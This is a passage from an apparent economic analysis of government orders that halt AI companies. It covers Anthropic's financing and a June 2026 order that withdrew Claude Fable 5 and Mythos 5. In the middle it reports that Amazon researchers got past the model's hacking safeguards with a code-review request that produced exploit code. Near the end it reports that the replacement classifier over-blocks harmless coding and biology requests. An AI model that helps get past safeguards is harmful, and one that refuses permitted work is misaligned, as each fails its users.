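- **Google** agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, and Anthropic can ask for it if it meets conditions that include revenue targets for the past 12 months. Google can defer the money tied to those targets. Anthropic has beaten them so far, but it is growing so fast that its latest quarter counts for a very large share of the total. If a stop had wiped out the third quarter of 2026, its revenue for the first nine months would have been $16.3 billion instead of $33.2 billion.
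- **Amazon** agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as new computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that the facility expires 30 months after the company's public listing. An order that delayed the capacity would delay the money, and nothing in the order would extend the deadline.

Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts, as Rijo reports, so outsiders can't calculate how long a stop would have to last before Google could defer.

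Lenders also finance the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would rely heavily on Anthropic's rent. An order that put the rent in doubt would make the next such deal more expensive, even if nobody could cancel the existing one.

A delayed share sale can matter more than any of these terms. If an order had made Anthropic postpone its November sale indefinitely, a complete stop would have used up the company's money about seven months sooner. Ortutay reports that several technology companies had recently dropped plans to sell shares because investors were nervous about the industry. An order lasting a few weeks could push a sale into a period like that and delay it for much longer than the order lasted.

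### A start-up with one cluster

The same order affects a small company very differently. A hypothetical start-up has $30 million in cash. It rents one cluster for $5 million a month, spends $2 million a month on staff and everything else, and earns $1 million a month from a product that runs on the same cluster. It loses $6 million a month, so its cash will last five months. That is enough, because investors have agreed to put in more money in three months, when its new model is finished.

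Officials then isolate the cluster and halt the training run for 90 days. Without income, the start-up now spends $7 million a month and can last about 4.3 months, or 130 days. By the simple formula it survives, because the order ends 40 days before the money runs out. But the new model is now three months late, so the investors won't pay until the sixth month, about seven weeks after the start-up runs out of money.

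The formula therefore needs another term. If L is the time between the end of the order and the arrival of new money, the company fails when:

T + L > C / (O − R)

L hardly matters for Anthropic, which has over a year of cash, but it determines the outcome for the start-up. Officials who looked only at the length of their order would miss that effect.

A start-up that rents its cluster by the month can at least stop paying sooner than Anthropic could, although it may not get the machines back. A start-up can also ask its investors for an emergency loan, but they know it has no alternative and can demand a large share of the company in return. Either way, it may survive the order in much worse shape. The same order, lasting the same time, can be economically reversible for a company with $130 billion in the bank but irreversible for one with $30 million.

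### Would investors flee?

When the government stops a company, the financial danger comes from lenders who can demand repayment and from new investors who stay away. Both matter much more if the company needs money soon. Existing shareholders who sell their shares to somebody else take no cash out of the company.

Investors also have a good reason to wait for a short stop to end, because the lost revenue would be small relative to the company's value. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in the November share sale, 18 days of Anthropic's revenue was about 0.2% of the company's value, and 90 days was about 1.1%.

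Investors might abandon the company because of what the order implies about the future. Suppose a permanent ban on the company's main models would halve its value, and the order makes investors think such a ban is five percentage points more likely. The company's value should then fall by 2.5%, or about $37 billion, which is more than twice the revenue it would lose in 90 days. Investors' reaction therefore depends mostly on whether they believe the order is temporary and unlikely to recur.

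The evidence from 2026 favors waiting. In August, about two months after the Commerce Department's order, banks were expected to lend Anthropic more than the $10 billion it had sought, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic credit line could exceed $10 billion ahead of IPO*. Its previous credit line, from May 2025, was for $2.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks Billions of Dollars in New Credit Amid IPO Preparations*. This is good evidence that a short order doesn't drive lenders away from a large, fast-growing company, but weak evidence about a long order or a company whose growth had already stalled. The banks might also have offered more without the order.

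A delay in investment can harm a start-up as much as losing its investors. The invented start-up's investors never stopped believing in it, but they wanted to see the finished model before they paid, and by then the company had run out of money.

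## Do staff, customers and a technical lead come back after a stop?

Anthropic could pay its bills through more than a year of complete stoppage, but its researchers and customers can leave within days or weeks, and officials can't order them back when the stop ends. Competitors also keep the progress they make during the stop.

### How fast a research team can leave

AI researchers can move quickly because their skills are useful to any competitor with enough chips. Most US employees can quit without notice, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

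A team that breaks up during a stop is hard to rebuild. Its members remember things that nobody wrote down, such as why an earlier training run failed or which warnings engineers can safely ignore. New hires have to rediscover these things, sometimes through another failed run. People also want to work with colleagues they respect, so each departure makes the next one more likely.

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023, and by the end of Monday almost all of the company's staff had threatened to leave. Microsoft hired Altman a few hours before markets opened that Monday, after a weekend of failed negotiations, according to Fortune (2023). The same day, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's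 what you need to know*. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, as Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns and* (2023) reports. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023).

Ilya Sutskever signed even though he was on the board and had helped to remove Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quotes another signatory, the researcher Noam Brown, who wrote that unless Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman returned, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern."

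The board gave way, and Altman was chief executive again within a week (Hetzner, 2023). His firing was easy to reverse because the staff had only threatened to leave. If they had spent a month at Microsoft, with new contracts and projects, many might have stayed. The crisis may also have done some damage later. Sutskever and the technology chief, Mira Murati, both left in 2024 and went on to found competing companies, though it's hard to know how much the crisis had to do with it.

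In more recent cases, people did leave. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its founder and several of his colleagues. By the following August, Nvidia had a new Groq-based system in full production, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Groq stayed in business, but the development of its chips had moved to Nvidia with the people who left.

Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, seems to have coped better. It lost two co-founders to OpenAI in January 2026, including its technology chief, yet in the August call Nvidia listed its models among the leading open ones, which anyone can download. Nvidia is an investor, so its praise isn't neutral. Still, the listing suggests that a well-funded laboratory can lose some of its leaders and stay competitive.

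A government stop would differ from all three cases. OpenAI's employees were angry with their own board, which could give them what they wanted. A threat to resign would put less pressure on officials. Staff and management would usually be on the same side under a government order, which might make staff more loyal for a few weeks. But staff would also have less to do, and a researcher who expected officials to renew the order would have good reason to talk to recruiters.

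Microsoft's offer made the OpenAI threat credible, and other companies could make a similar offer only if the order left them free to work. If officials pause one training run, the company can move people to other projects. But an order that singles out particular employees, as the June 2026 order did with Anthropic's foreign staff, gives those people a reason to leave even while the company keeps operating. An 18-day stop looks too short to make most staff leave. A 90-day stop is riskier, but none of these cases directly tests it.

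### Why customers may not return

A business that builds on an AI model has to adapt its instructions to that model, test the results, check the supplier's security and sign a contract. Having to repeat this work for another model normally discourages the business from switching. A stop can force it to switch anyway, and the prospect of doing the work again then discourages it from coming back.

Suppose an insurer spends $300,000 moving its claims software to another model during a stop. When officials lift the order, moving back would cost $150,000, because the insurer still has its old software. It slightly prefers the original model, which would save it $10,000 a month. The insurer should return only if:

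monthly benefit × months the benefit lasts > cost of moving back

The benefit would have to last more than 15 months. Both suppliers will probably have released several new models by then, so the insurer stays with its current supplier.

Customers who already use several suppliers can return the same day, because they only have to redirect their requests. They may still send less work than before, having learned that a supplier can suddenly become unavailable. A company with more demand than computing capacity, as Anthropic describes itself, could replace some of the lost business with other customers, so its sales might recover even if many of the original customers never return.

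### Nvidia's Chinese customers

Sales can recover poorly after officials ease an order, as they did for Nvidia's H20 chip. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for Chinese buyers. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the chip to China. Five days later it added that the rule would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The order was never meant to be temporary, but officials eased it after about three months.

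Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended on April 27, but US export controls kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8.0 billion of sales in the next quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It also wrote down $4.5 billion for unsold chips and supplies it had agreed to buy. According to *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls*, chief executive Jensen Huang said that Nvidia couldn't weaken the chip any further to satisfy the rules and that China's AI industry was moving on without it.

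The US government began issuing licenses in July 2025, and in August it announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds. According to Fortune (2025), a few Chinese customers had received licenses, but Nvidia sold no H20s to China that quarter and the government hadn't published a rule on its 15% share. A day later, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia thought it might sell up to $5 billion in the following quarter if political tensions eased. But Chinese regulators had questioned the company about alleged security risks in the H20 and urged Chinese businesses to avoid the chip.

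Actual sales were about $50 million. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company said that large orders hadn't come because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Without the license rule, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the April quarter. Sales fell to zero and then recovered to $0.05 billion:

recovery ratio = (0.05 − 0) / (7.1 − 0) = 0.7%

In late 2025, President Trump agreed to allow sales of a better chip, the H200, and officials began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A US official said in mid-July that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's Chinese news report *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

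| Quarter ended | Chip | Nvidia's sales of it to China | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion, with another $2.5 billion blocked | US license rule, from April 9 |
| July 2025 | H20 | None | US license rule, until July |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | Chinese policy and competition |
| July 2026 | H200 | Less than $0.9 billion | Chinese import limits |
| October 2026 | H200 | $2.4 billion | Chinese import limits |

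Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China altogether. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced the halt on November 17, 2026, without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. The halt has several possible causes. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US had issued new export rules the day before. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to* (2026) adds that Nvidia's Chinese business was under heavier scrutiny after reports that Huang, who had just resigned, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Beijing was also still limiting imports.

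### How much of the loss did the US order cause?

The order clearly caused the losses up to July 2025, because Chinese companies were buying H20s until the US blocked the sales. The missed sales came to about $10.5 billion over two quarters. The $4.5 billion write-down partly overlaps with that figure, so adding the two would overstate the loss.

After July 2025, Chinese policy mattered more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large imports. Several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million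 of a less powerful Nvidia chip that the export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. If Nvidia delivers those, its Chinese sales could far exceed their old level, though with a different product.

The two causes are partly linked. Beijing limits imports because it doesn't want to depend on US technology, and the April 2025 order showed how quickly Washington could cut off a chip that Chinese companies relied on. But China was already trying to build its own chip industry, so the order can't be the only reason for the import limits. The US order probably caused nearly all of the early loss and an unknown share of the later one.

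Nvidia reported that its total quarterly revenue rose from $44.1 billion to $115.8 billion in the meantime. China would have provided about 15% of revenue from these chips in the April 2025 quarter without the license rule, but provided only 2% in the October 2026 quarter. Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand elsewhere, so losing China cost it less than those percentages suggest.

The H20 case is a strong warning that an AI developer may not win back foreign customers after a stop, because their governments may decide that relying on a supplier Washington can block is too risky. The case is much less relevant to American customers, since no foreign government can keep them from returning.

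### How large is a technical lead?

A company's lead is the time its closest rival needs to reach what the company can do today. If an order stops all its research, the lead shrinks by up to a day for every day of the stop. At that maximum rate, a company with a 30-day lead would be 12 days ahead after an 18-day stop, 15 days behind after 45 days, and 60 days behind after 90 days.

The top AI companies' technical leads are probably short. *Our latest work*, from the research organization Epoch AI, shows that the top two models on its capabilities index in November 2026 were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With competitors that close, even an 18-day stop could change which company is ahead.

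American models have a longer lead over Chinese ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. An 18-day stop would use up about 8% of that lead, and a 90-day stop about 42%. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Any model that a stopped company withholds will therefore have to compete with free ones fairly soon.

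Falling prices are another way to measure the cost of delay. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. After a stop of T days, the share of the original cost that remains is:

13^(−T/365)

The cost therefore falls by about 12% in 18 days and 47% in 90 days. Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an analysis in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

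| Yearly fall in cost | After 18 days | After 45 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 6% | 13% | 25% |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI, September 2026) | 12% | 27% | 47% |
| 24.5-fold | 15% | 33% | 55% |

On the middle estimate, by the time a model returns after 90 days, competitors can offer the same performance for about half the earlier cost. The company's revenue won't necessarily halve, because lower prices attract more use and its own engineers may have cut its costs too. The engineers could do that if the order only kept the model from customers, but not if it stopped the whole company.

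### Why a late model is worth less

A new model earns the most while nobody else can match it, and competitors decide when that period ends. Suppose a model would have had the market to itself for six months and earned an extra $1 billion of profit a month. If a paused training run delays it by three months, it earns the extra profit for only three months, and the company loses $3 billion even if the model is as good as planned.

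A delay sets a company back further when AI models do much of its research, because an order that bars the company from using its own models internally also slows work on their successors. If models do 60% of the research and nobody can take over their share, the company loses 54 days of progress under a 90-day order. If they do 90%, it loses 81 days.

Faster progress also widens the capability gap that each lost day creates. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every six months, a rival that starts level and keeps working will be 1.4 times as capable as the stopped company after 90 days. If better models speed up research until capability doubles every two months, the rival will be 2.8 times as capable. The stopped company is 90 days behind in both cases, but customers will notice the second gap much more easily.

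### Can a company regain its lead?

Followers often overtake leaders in this industry, so losing first place needn't be permanent. A follower can copy published methods and avoid experiments that others have shown to fail. A company returning from a 90-day stop could do the same, and might need less than 90 days of work to catch up.

This is a good argument against treating a lost lead as fatal, but the loss still matters. Companies that overtake a leader have usually been working the whole time. If first place changes hands every three months, a company can miss its entire turn during a 90-day stop. It may lead again later, but competitors keep the customers and income they gained in the meantime.

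Growth rates give a rough idea of how long recovery could take. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a 90-day stop delayed Anthropic's growth by 90 days and changed nothing else, its spending would be 29% below plan, and it would need about 14 months from the start of the order to regain its original position relative to OpenAI. Without the order, its spending relative to OpenAI's would have risen by about 40% in those 14 months, so Anthropic could regain its old position and still have lasting damage. Its suppliers would probably keep delivering during the stop, which would shorten the recovery.

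### Stopping one company or all of them

If officials stop every US developer at once, each company suffers less lasting damage than if it were stopped alone. Researchers have fewer places to go, and customers can't sign with another US developer that has a newer model. The US companies' ranking among themselves also stays roughly the same, because they all lose the same number of days.

Even during a general stop, customers can download an open model and run it on their own machines, and some will find it good enough to keep. Foreign developers can continue too. If Chinese companies kept their pace through a 90-day US stop, they could close about 42% of a seven-month gap. They may be slower, because they have less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, which is in Tennessee.

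Stopping every developer would also cost much more in total, since each would keep paying for idle machines. Officials who suspect a flaw in one company's model would struggle to justify stopping the others to protect that company's market position. They are more likely to stop only that company, and its staff and customers can then move to competitors.

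## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic's leading models leave behind?

In June 2026 US officials acted against one company, Anthropic, and left its competitors alone. Their order lasted 18 days, during which Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from customers. Anthropic withdrew models rather than pausing training, so the case is weak evidence about stopped training runs or isolated clusters, but much better evidence about the signal an order sends. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, calls it the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

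### From launch to lifting

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both run on the same underlying model, which the company considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

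On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes.

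The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. Willison (2026) records in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the script stopped working at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the directive. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

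Officials undid the order in stages. On June 26 they let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). They lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards. Restarting Fable 5 therefore took about a day, which fits the evidence that companies can easily bring back a withdrawn model. Mythos 5 took longer to return in full. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

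### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on June 13. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, according to Sacks. Sacks said the administration then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem. Other officials called the order a last resort.

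The news outlet Semafor reported that officials also acted because they suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the company, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had obtained working attack code for one of them. When Anthropic later tested its claim more carefully, every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

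Several outside experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. But Lawfare published a commentary accusing the company of repeatedly making an enemy of the White House for no reason.

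In both accounts, Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard and Anthropic kept Fable 5 running after officials objected. The accounts differ on whether the result was dangerous. The published evidence supports Anthropic's view, though most of it comes from the company's own tests. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

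Sacks's statement probably helped keep the order short, because he named something Anthropic could fix. The company trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic could do this without agreeing that the flaw was serious. If officials had acted out of general distrust of the company, no engineering fix could have ended the order. Some critics suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this.

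### How an order changes expectations

Investors and customers can't see what officials are thinking, so they draw conclusions from what officials do. After an order like this one, investors may expect the state to intervene again, and customers may decide that the supply is unreliable. Both conclusions hurt the company. But investors and customers may also conclude that the product must be very powerful, since the government stopped it, and that can help the company.

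Lifting the order doesn't erase these conclusions. It gives people a second piece of evidence to set beside the first. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that the government is hostile to a company. They believe that a hostile government would issue such an order in a given year with a probability of 50%, and an ordinary government with a probability of 5%. Once the order arrives, they should revise their estimate:

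chance of hostility = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 71%

Officials then lift the order within three weeks. Investors think a hostile government would do that 30% of the time and an ordinary one 80% of the time:

chance of hostility = (0.71 × 0.30) / (0.71 × 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.80) = 48%

The quick lifting lowered the estimated chance that the government is hostile, but by less than half of the amount the order had raised it. To bring the estimate back to 20%, an ordinary government would have to be ten times as likely as a hostile one to lift the order that fast. These numbers are invented, but the estimate will stay above its starting point whenever the order is stronger evidence of hostility than the lifting is of goodwill.

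Some observers reasoned this way at the time. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that the two sides would make up within 48 hours, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again." The truce took longer than he expected, and the second order he predicted didn't come when he said it would. But investors had heard the prediction while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. On the night of the order, Kahn (2026) asked in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* whether they would lose enthusiasm for a company that the government kept singling out.

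### Foreign customers got the clearest warning

The directive applied to people by nationality, so customers outside the United States had the most reason to doubt that their access would last. Their politicians reacted within two days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call." The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on American providers.

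At the G7 summit, President Macron suggested that Europeans wouldn't buy American models if they feared Washington might cut off their access, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026).

A European company couldn't protect itself by moving to another American supplier. An administration official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. That limits how many customers Anthropic would lose to OpenAI, but it strengthens the case for models from outside the United States. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicts that countries that saw the cutoff will build their own leading models or turn to less restrictive partners.

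So far the evidence is only what politicians said, and those who want a domestic AI industry had reason to play up the episode. No published figures show foreign customers leaving Anthropic because of it. They may not have a good alternative yet, since Linthicum thought that China had its own models but Europe had "no real answer." Nvidia's experience in China suggests that any loss of customers will come when local suppliers are good enough or a government tells companies to use them, which could be years after officials lifted the order.

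Customers also had immediate work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

### American businesses kept paying

The payments company Ramp tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay, using card and bill payments from more than 70,000 US businesses. Its reports cover May, before the order (*How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*), June (*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 2026), July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*), and August (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026).

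| Month in 2026 | Share of businesses paying Anthropic | Change, in percentage points | Share paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% |
| June (order from June 12) | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% |

Anthropic gained customers in June, the month of the order, while OpenAI gained none. Anthropic gained fewer than in May, but its growth kept slowing after the order ended, as did growth across the whole market. If the order had been the main cause of the June slowdown, Anthropic's growth should have picked up in July.

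American businesses didn't move quickly to open models either. Ramp estimates their use from payments to platforms that offer many models, including open and Chinese ones. The share of AI-spending businesses that used these platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. The share grew by about 0.26 percentage points a month through June and 0.30 afterwards, so the order made no obvious difference.

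Sales may still have fallen, because these figures measure the number of paying businesses, not how much each one pays. A company still counts as a customer if it lost access to Fable 5 and kept using Opus, or if it cut its spending by half.

Revenue is a better measure. The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualized revenue (one month's sales multiplied by 12) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

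The lost sales were probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If growth had been steady from May to July, annualized revenue in June would have been about $55 billion, or $150 million a day. After its return, Fable 5 accounted for about 11% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models. Applying that share to the 18 days:

$150 million × 0.11 × 18 = about $300 million

The actual loss would be smaller if many customers switched to Opus in the meantime, and larger if a smooth launch would have drawn more of them to Fable 5. At 11%, Fable 5 would have added about $6 billion to annualized revenue, a third of the $18 billion that Anthropic gained over those two months. Its absence could therefore have visibly slowed growth in June, as Hammond reports, while costing Anthropic very little relative to its size.

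### Did the order advertise Fable 5?

Yellow's *Anthropic Tops OpenAI In Business AI Spending Despite Trump Feud* quotes Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, on how the dispute would affect Anthropic: "If anything, it'll probably boost them." He reasoned that buyers often take regulators' attention as proof that a model is powerful. There was a precedent, since Anthropic's strongest month for business adoption followed the Pentagon's action against it in March. Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) found in March that major partners and customers were leaving their contracts with the company unchanged.

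The March dispute isn't a close precedent. Anthropic was then refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and some buyers may have admired that. In June officials accused it of leaving a security flaw open, and the same buyers could reasonably think worse of the company for that.

Any publicity the order gave Fable 5 didn't lead to many sales. In July the model made up 6% of the tokens, or pieces of text, that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending on its models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on OpenAI's models. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reports that Fable 5's share of spending had stalled at 11% by late August. The usual explanation is that Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic may still have gained from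 the attention, since a business that heard about Fable 5 could sign up and use a cheaper model.

Hammond also quotes Kharazian blaming data-retention rules imposed by the Trump administration, but the rules seem to have been Anthropic's own. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic described keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days as its own policy, adopted to detect jailbreaks. The policy may have put customers off, but it isn't an effect of the order.

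The order took away some of the time when Fable 5 had little competition. The model was on sale for three days before it was withdrawn for 18, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July. Even if that release came on the last day of the month, Fable 5 was unavailable for more than a third of the time between its launch and GPT-5.6's. In late July Anthropic also released Opus 5, a cheaper model that soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. With such a short time at the top, Fable 5 couldn't easily make up the lost days. But it might not have sold much better in June, since customers found it too expensive in July.

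### What one forecaster thought the order cost

FutureSearch, which makes forecasting software, had a financial model of Anthropic before the order and ran it again during the order and after it was lifted. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives the results. Its low-end valuation is for 90 days after Anthropic's IPO, and FutureSearch thought there was a 10% chance that the company would be worth less than that.

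| Forecast | Before the order | June 18, during the order | July 1, after the lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a share sale before May 21, 2027 | About 88% | About 78% | No new figure |
| Low-end valuation | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Median valuation | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Latest likely date of the sale | May 2027 | April 2028 | During 2027 |

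FutureSearch expected Anthropic to go public in December 2026 with or without the order, but thought the order made a long delay more likely. The company would have to describe the order to investors as a serious risk, and regulators might ask extra questions about it. One more round of questions could push the offering past the holidays and into 2027.

The low-end valuation gives a recovery ratio:

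recovery ratio = (720 − 627) / (750 − 627) = 93/123 = 76%

FutureSearch estimates that half to three-quarters of the damage to its low-end forecasts went away. The rest remained because investors now knew the government could switch off Anthropic's main product.

The ratio has the weakness of any before-and-after comparison. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June at a very high price, and FutureSearch credits that sale, not the order, with raising its median for Anthropic by about 4%. If the sale raised the low end by the same proportion, the low-end valuation without the order would have been about $779 billion, not $750 billion:

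adjusted recovery ratio = (720 − 627) / (779 − 627) = 93/152 = 61%

The remaining gap would then be $59 billion instead of $30 billion, so a small change in the assumption about what would have happened without the order nearly doubles the estimate of lasting damage.

All of these figures are one forecaster's model outputs, and nobody bought or sold anything at $627 billion. Some of the movement also has little to do with the order. For example, the top of the valuation range rose from $1.60 trillion to $1.84 trillion while the order was in force. FutureSearch overestimated how long the order would last. On June 18 its median date for Fable 5's return was July 22, and it thought the model might stay off until the end of January 2027. Part of the $123 billion fall therefore reflected fear of a much longer order, which disappeared when officials lifted this one.

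### The November share sale

Anthropic went public on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had forecast in June. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic also increased the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, so its value rose by about 55% in the half-year that included the order.

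This is good evidence that an 18-day withdrawal doesn't cripple a company like Anthropic. It doesn't show that the order did no damage, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each dollar of the share price corresponds to about $18 billion of company value. If the order had permanently reduced Anthropic's value by $30 billion, the share price would have been less than $2 lower. The planned price range was $8 wide, so a loss of that size would be undetectable.

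Anthropic's growth would also have hidden a much larger loss. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that US businesses' AI spending reached a new peak in October. By November, the stock market had become less favorable after a sell-off in technology shares and the upheaval at Nvidia. In August, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, according to Hammond. The final figure was well below that, but weak demand for Fable 5 and the sell-off explain the shortfall better than an order that had ended months earlier.

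The order was also mild compared with what officials could do under some of the proposed powers. It affected two models that had been on sale for three days. Customers could keep using Opus 4.8, and most had built nothing that depended on Fable 5. A customer that had spent a year building software on the withdrawn model would have had far more reason to leave. Eighteen days is less time than many large businesses need to choose and approve a new supplier.

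The timing also helped, because Anthropic had filed its first confidential papers for the share sale earlier in June and so had five months to bring back the models, report strong sales and let investors calm down. The same order in the second week of November might have postponed the share sale.

### What outlasted the order

Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions. The order may not explain all of these complaints, since Fable 5 already had biology safeguards at launch and Anthropic had deliberately set its hacking safeguards to block many harmless requests. But the extra false alarms in coding came directly from the fix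 that ended the order.

Anthropic promised to reduce them, so this damage may fade. But the idea of technical reversibility doesn't account for it. Engineers could restart the same model within a day, yet officials lifted the order only after Anthropic had changed how the model behaved for its users. Whenever officials attach a condition like that, the company gets back an altered product.

The company also made four commitments to the government when the order ended:

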